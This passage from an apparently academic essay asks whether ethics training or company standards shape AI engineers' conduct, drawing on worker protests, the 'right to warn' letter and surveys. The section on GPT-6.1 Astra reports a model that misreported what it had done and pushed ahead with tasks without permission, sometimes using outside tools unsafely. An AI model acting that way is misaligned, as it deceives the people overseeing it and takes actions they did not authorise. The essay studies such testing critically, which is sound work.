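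Widder and Nafus set out three ways to respond. Companies could accept modularity and have each engineer add what she knows to a document that accompanies the model. They could strengthen the links between modules, for example by having customers routinely ask suppliers how they got their data and what they paid the people who labelled it. Or developers could stop building for unknown users and work closely with one community, which is slower and hard to imagine for a general-purpose model. A course could teach the second approach fairly easily, since students can practise questioning suppliers.

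### Acting together

People with little power can gain some by acting together, but only two of Widder and colleagues' participants brought up unions, and one of them had tried to organise alone. *The Future of Tech Labor* (2025) draws on interviews with 44 American technology workers who had joined organising efforts, and describes these workers as short of "levers for ethical accountability".

The best-known successful protest by employees was at Google in 2018. Roughly 4,000 of them, about one in twenty, signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. But the programme continued with other companies, including Palantir, and in 2025 Google dropped the promise about weapons.

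Miklian and Hoelscher mention this protest and one at Microsoft in 2025 over the company's ties to the Israeli military. Microsoft fired several of the protesters. That September it cut off some services to an Israeli military unit after the *Guardian* reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Nobody outside the company can say how much the protests and the reporting each contributed to that decision.

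Staff at AI companies have also organised over the dangers of advanced AI. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" the public. They wanted companies to stop enforcing agreements that prevented criticism about risks, to provide an anonymous way to reach the board and regulators, and not to punish people who went public after other ways of reporting had failed. They argued that whistleblower laws mostly cover illegal conduct, while many of the dangers they feared were not yet regulated. Lena could lack protection for the same reason if releasing the model is reckless but lawful. California passed a law in 2025 that protects some employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks. The AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 appealed more to the American government than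 to their employers.

Abdalla and colleagues report that students underestimate how much their peers care, which matters because a protest needs people who know that others agree with them. Part of that result comes from the wording of a question, because the study compared respondents' own views with what they thought *most* graduates believed. On privacy, 22% were strongly concerned themselves and 1% thought most graduates were, which is consistent because most graduates weren't. The evidence on mental health is better, since 43% thought most graduates had no concern about working for a company that harms it, while only 26% had none themselves. A lecturer could correct that impression with a five-minute anonymous poll.

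None of these accounts compares the education of people who protested with that of colleagues who didn't. Researchers could look up the degrees of named signatories and check whether those degrees required an ethics course when the signatories were students. People who sign under their own names may be unusual in other ways, such as having savings or being able to find another job easily, so researchers would have to compare them with colleagues of similar seniority.

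### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

Lena's decision has a recent real counterpart. OpenAI had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but in late September it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in the *Wall Street Journal*, gives the fullest account. Researchers raised concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less consistently honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also more likely to push ahead with a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

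The researchers had an advantage over most of the engineers whom Widder and colleagues interviewed because their company already tested for these faults and had a standard that a model could fail. They did not have to persuade a manager that honesty matters or threaten to resign. The published accounts do not record who made the final decision or whether anyone argued for release.

It was also an easier case than Lena's. A model that misreports its own work and exceeds its instructions is both unsafe and a bad product, and paying customers would soon complain. It resembles the crane error, which the company was happy to fix. A model that could help a novice make a weapon may work perfectly for every honest customer, so delaying it costs the company money and pleases almost none of those customers. Zeff says major developers rarely drop a release over safety. Outsiders would also be less likely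 to hear about it when a company released a model over its testers' objections, so this one case can't show how often companies keep to such standards.

### Company standards and the people who apply them

The case that organisations matter more than training is fairly strong. The engineer with the crane and the insurance feature had the same education in both cases but got opposite results. In Miklian and Hoelscher's survey, 81% of developers said that their company leader's personal beliefs had a fair amount or a great deal of influence on its products. Executives can also make the ethical choice without help from engineers. One of Widder and Nafus's interviewees learned from an announcement that his company had cancelled two of his team's large contracts over ethical concerns. He agreed with the decision but would have liked to take part in it.

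The reply is that people with training write and apply the standards. Someone at OpenAI had to think that a model should ask before using outside tools, turn that into a test, and decide what counted as failing. Someone then had to report a result that would stop a launch. Harvard's safety students practise parts of this work when they replicate experiments on misbehaving models. If training matters mainly through a few people in such posts, a survey of 129 job-seekers or 421 developers would miss its effect, because hardly any respondents would hold one of those posts. This also partly answers the complaint that ethics courses produce solitary saviours, since a person who writes a good test does not have to prevent harm alone.

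But the reply shows only that somebody's knowledge mattered, and that person may not have learned it in a university course. The reports on GPT-6.1 Astra don't cover where the researchers learned to test models. They could have learned it at work, and people who take safety jobs were probably already interested in the subject. Expertise is also of limited use without authority. One of Widder and Nafus's interviewees brought up Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's team on ethical AI and lost her job in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. (Google said she resigned, and she said it fired her.) He took her departure to mean that Google cared about ethics only until ethics affected the business.

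Selling and Strimling (2026) note in *Shaping AI from within* that researchers still know little about how developers use what power they have. Cech and Finelli's survey comes closest to connecting engineers' education with their conduct, but it relies on respondents' memories. If organisations matter most, engineers with similar training should behave differently at different companies. The gap between social media and business software suggests that they do, though each kind of company may attract different people. Finding out whether training adds anything would require comparing engineers with different training who work under the same rules. A large AI company could do this with its own records, which show what its engineers studied and, if it logs safety objections, who raised them.
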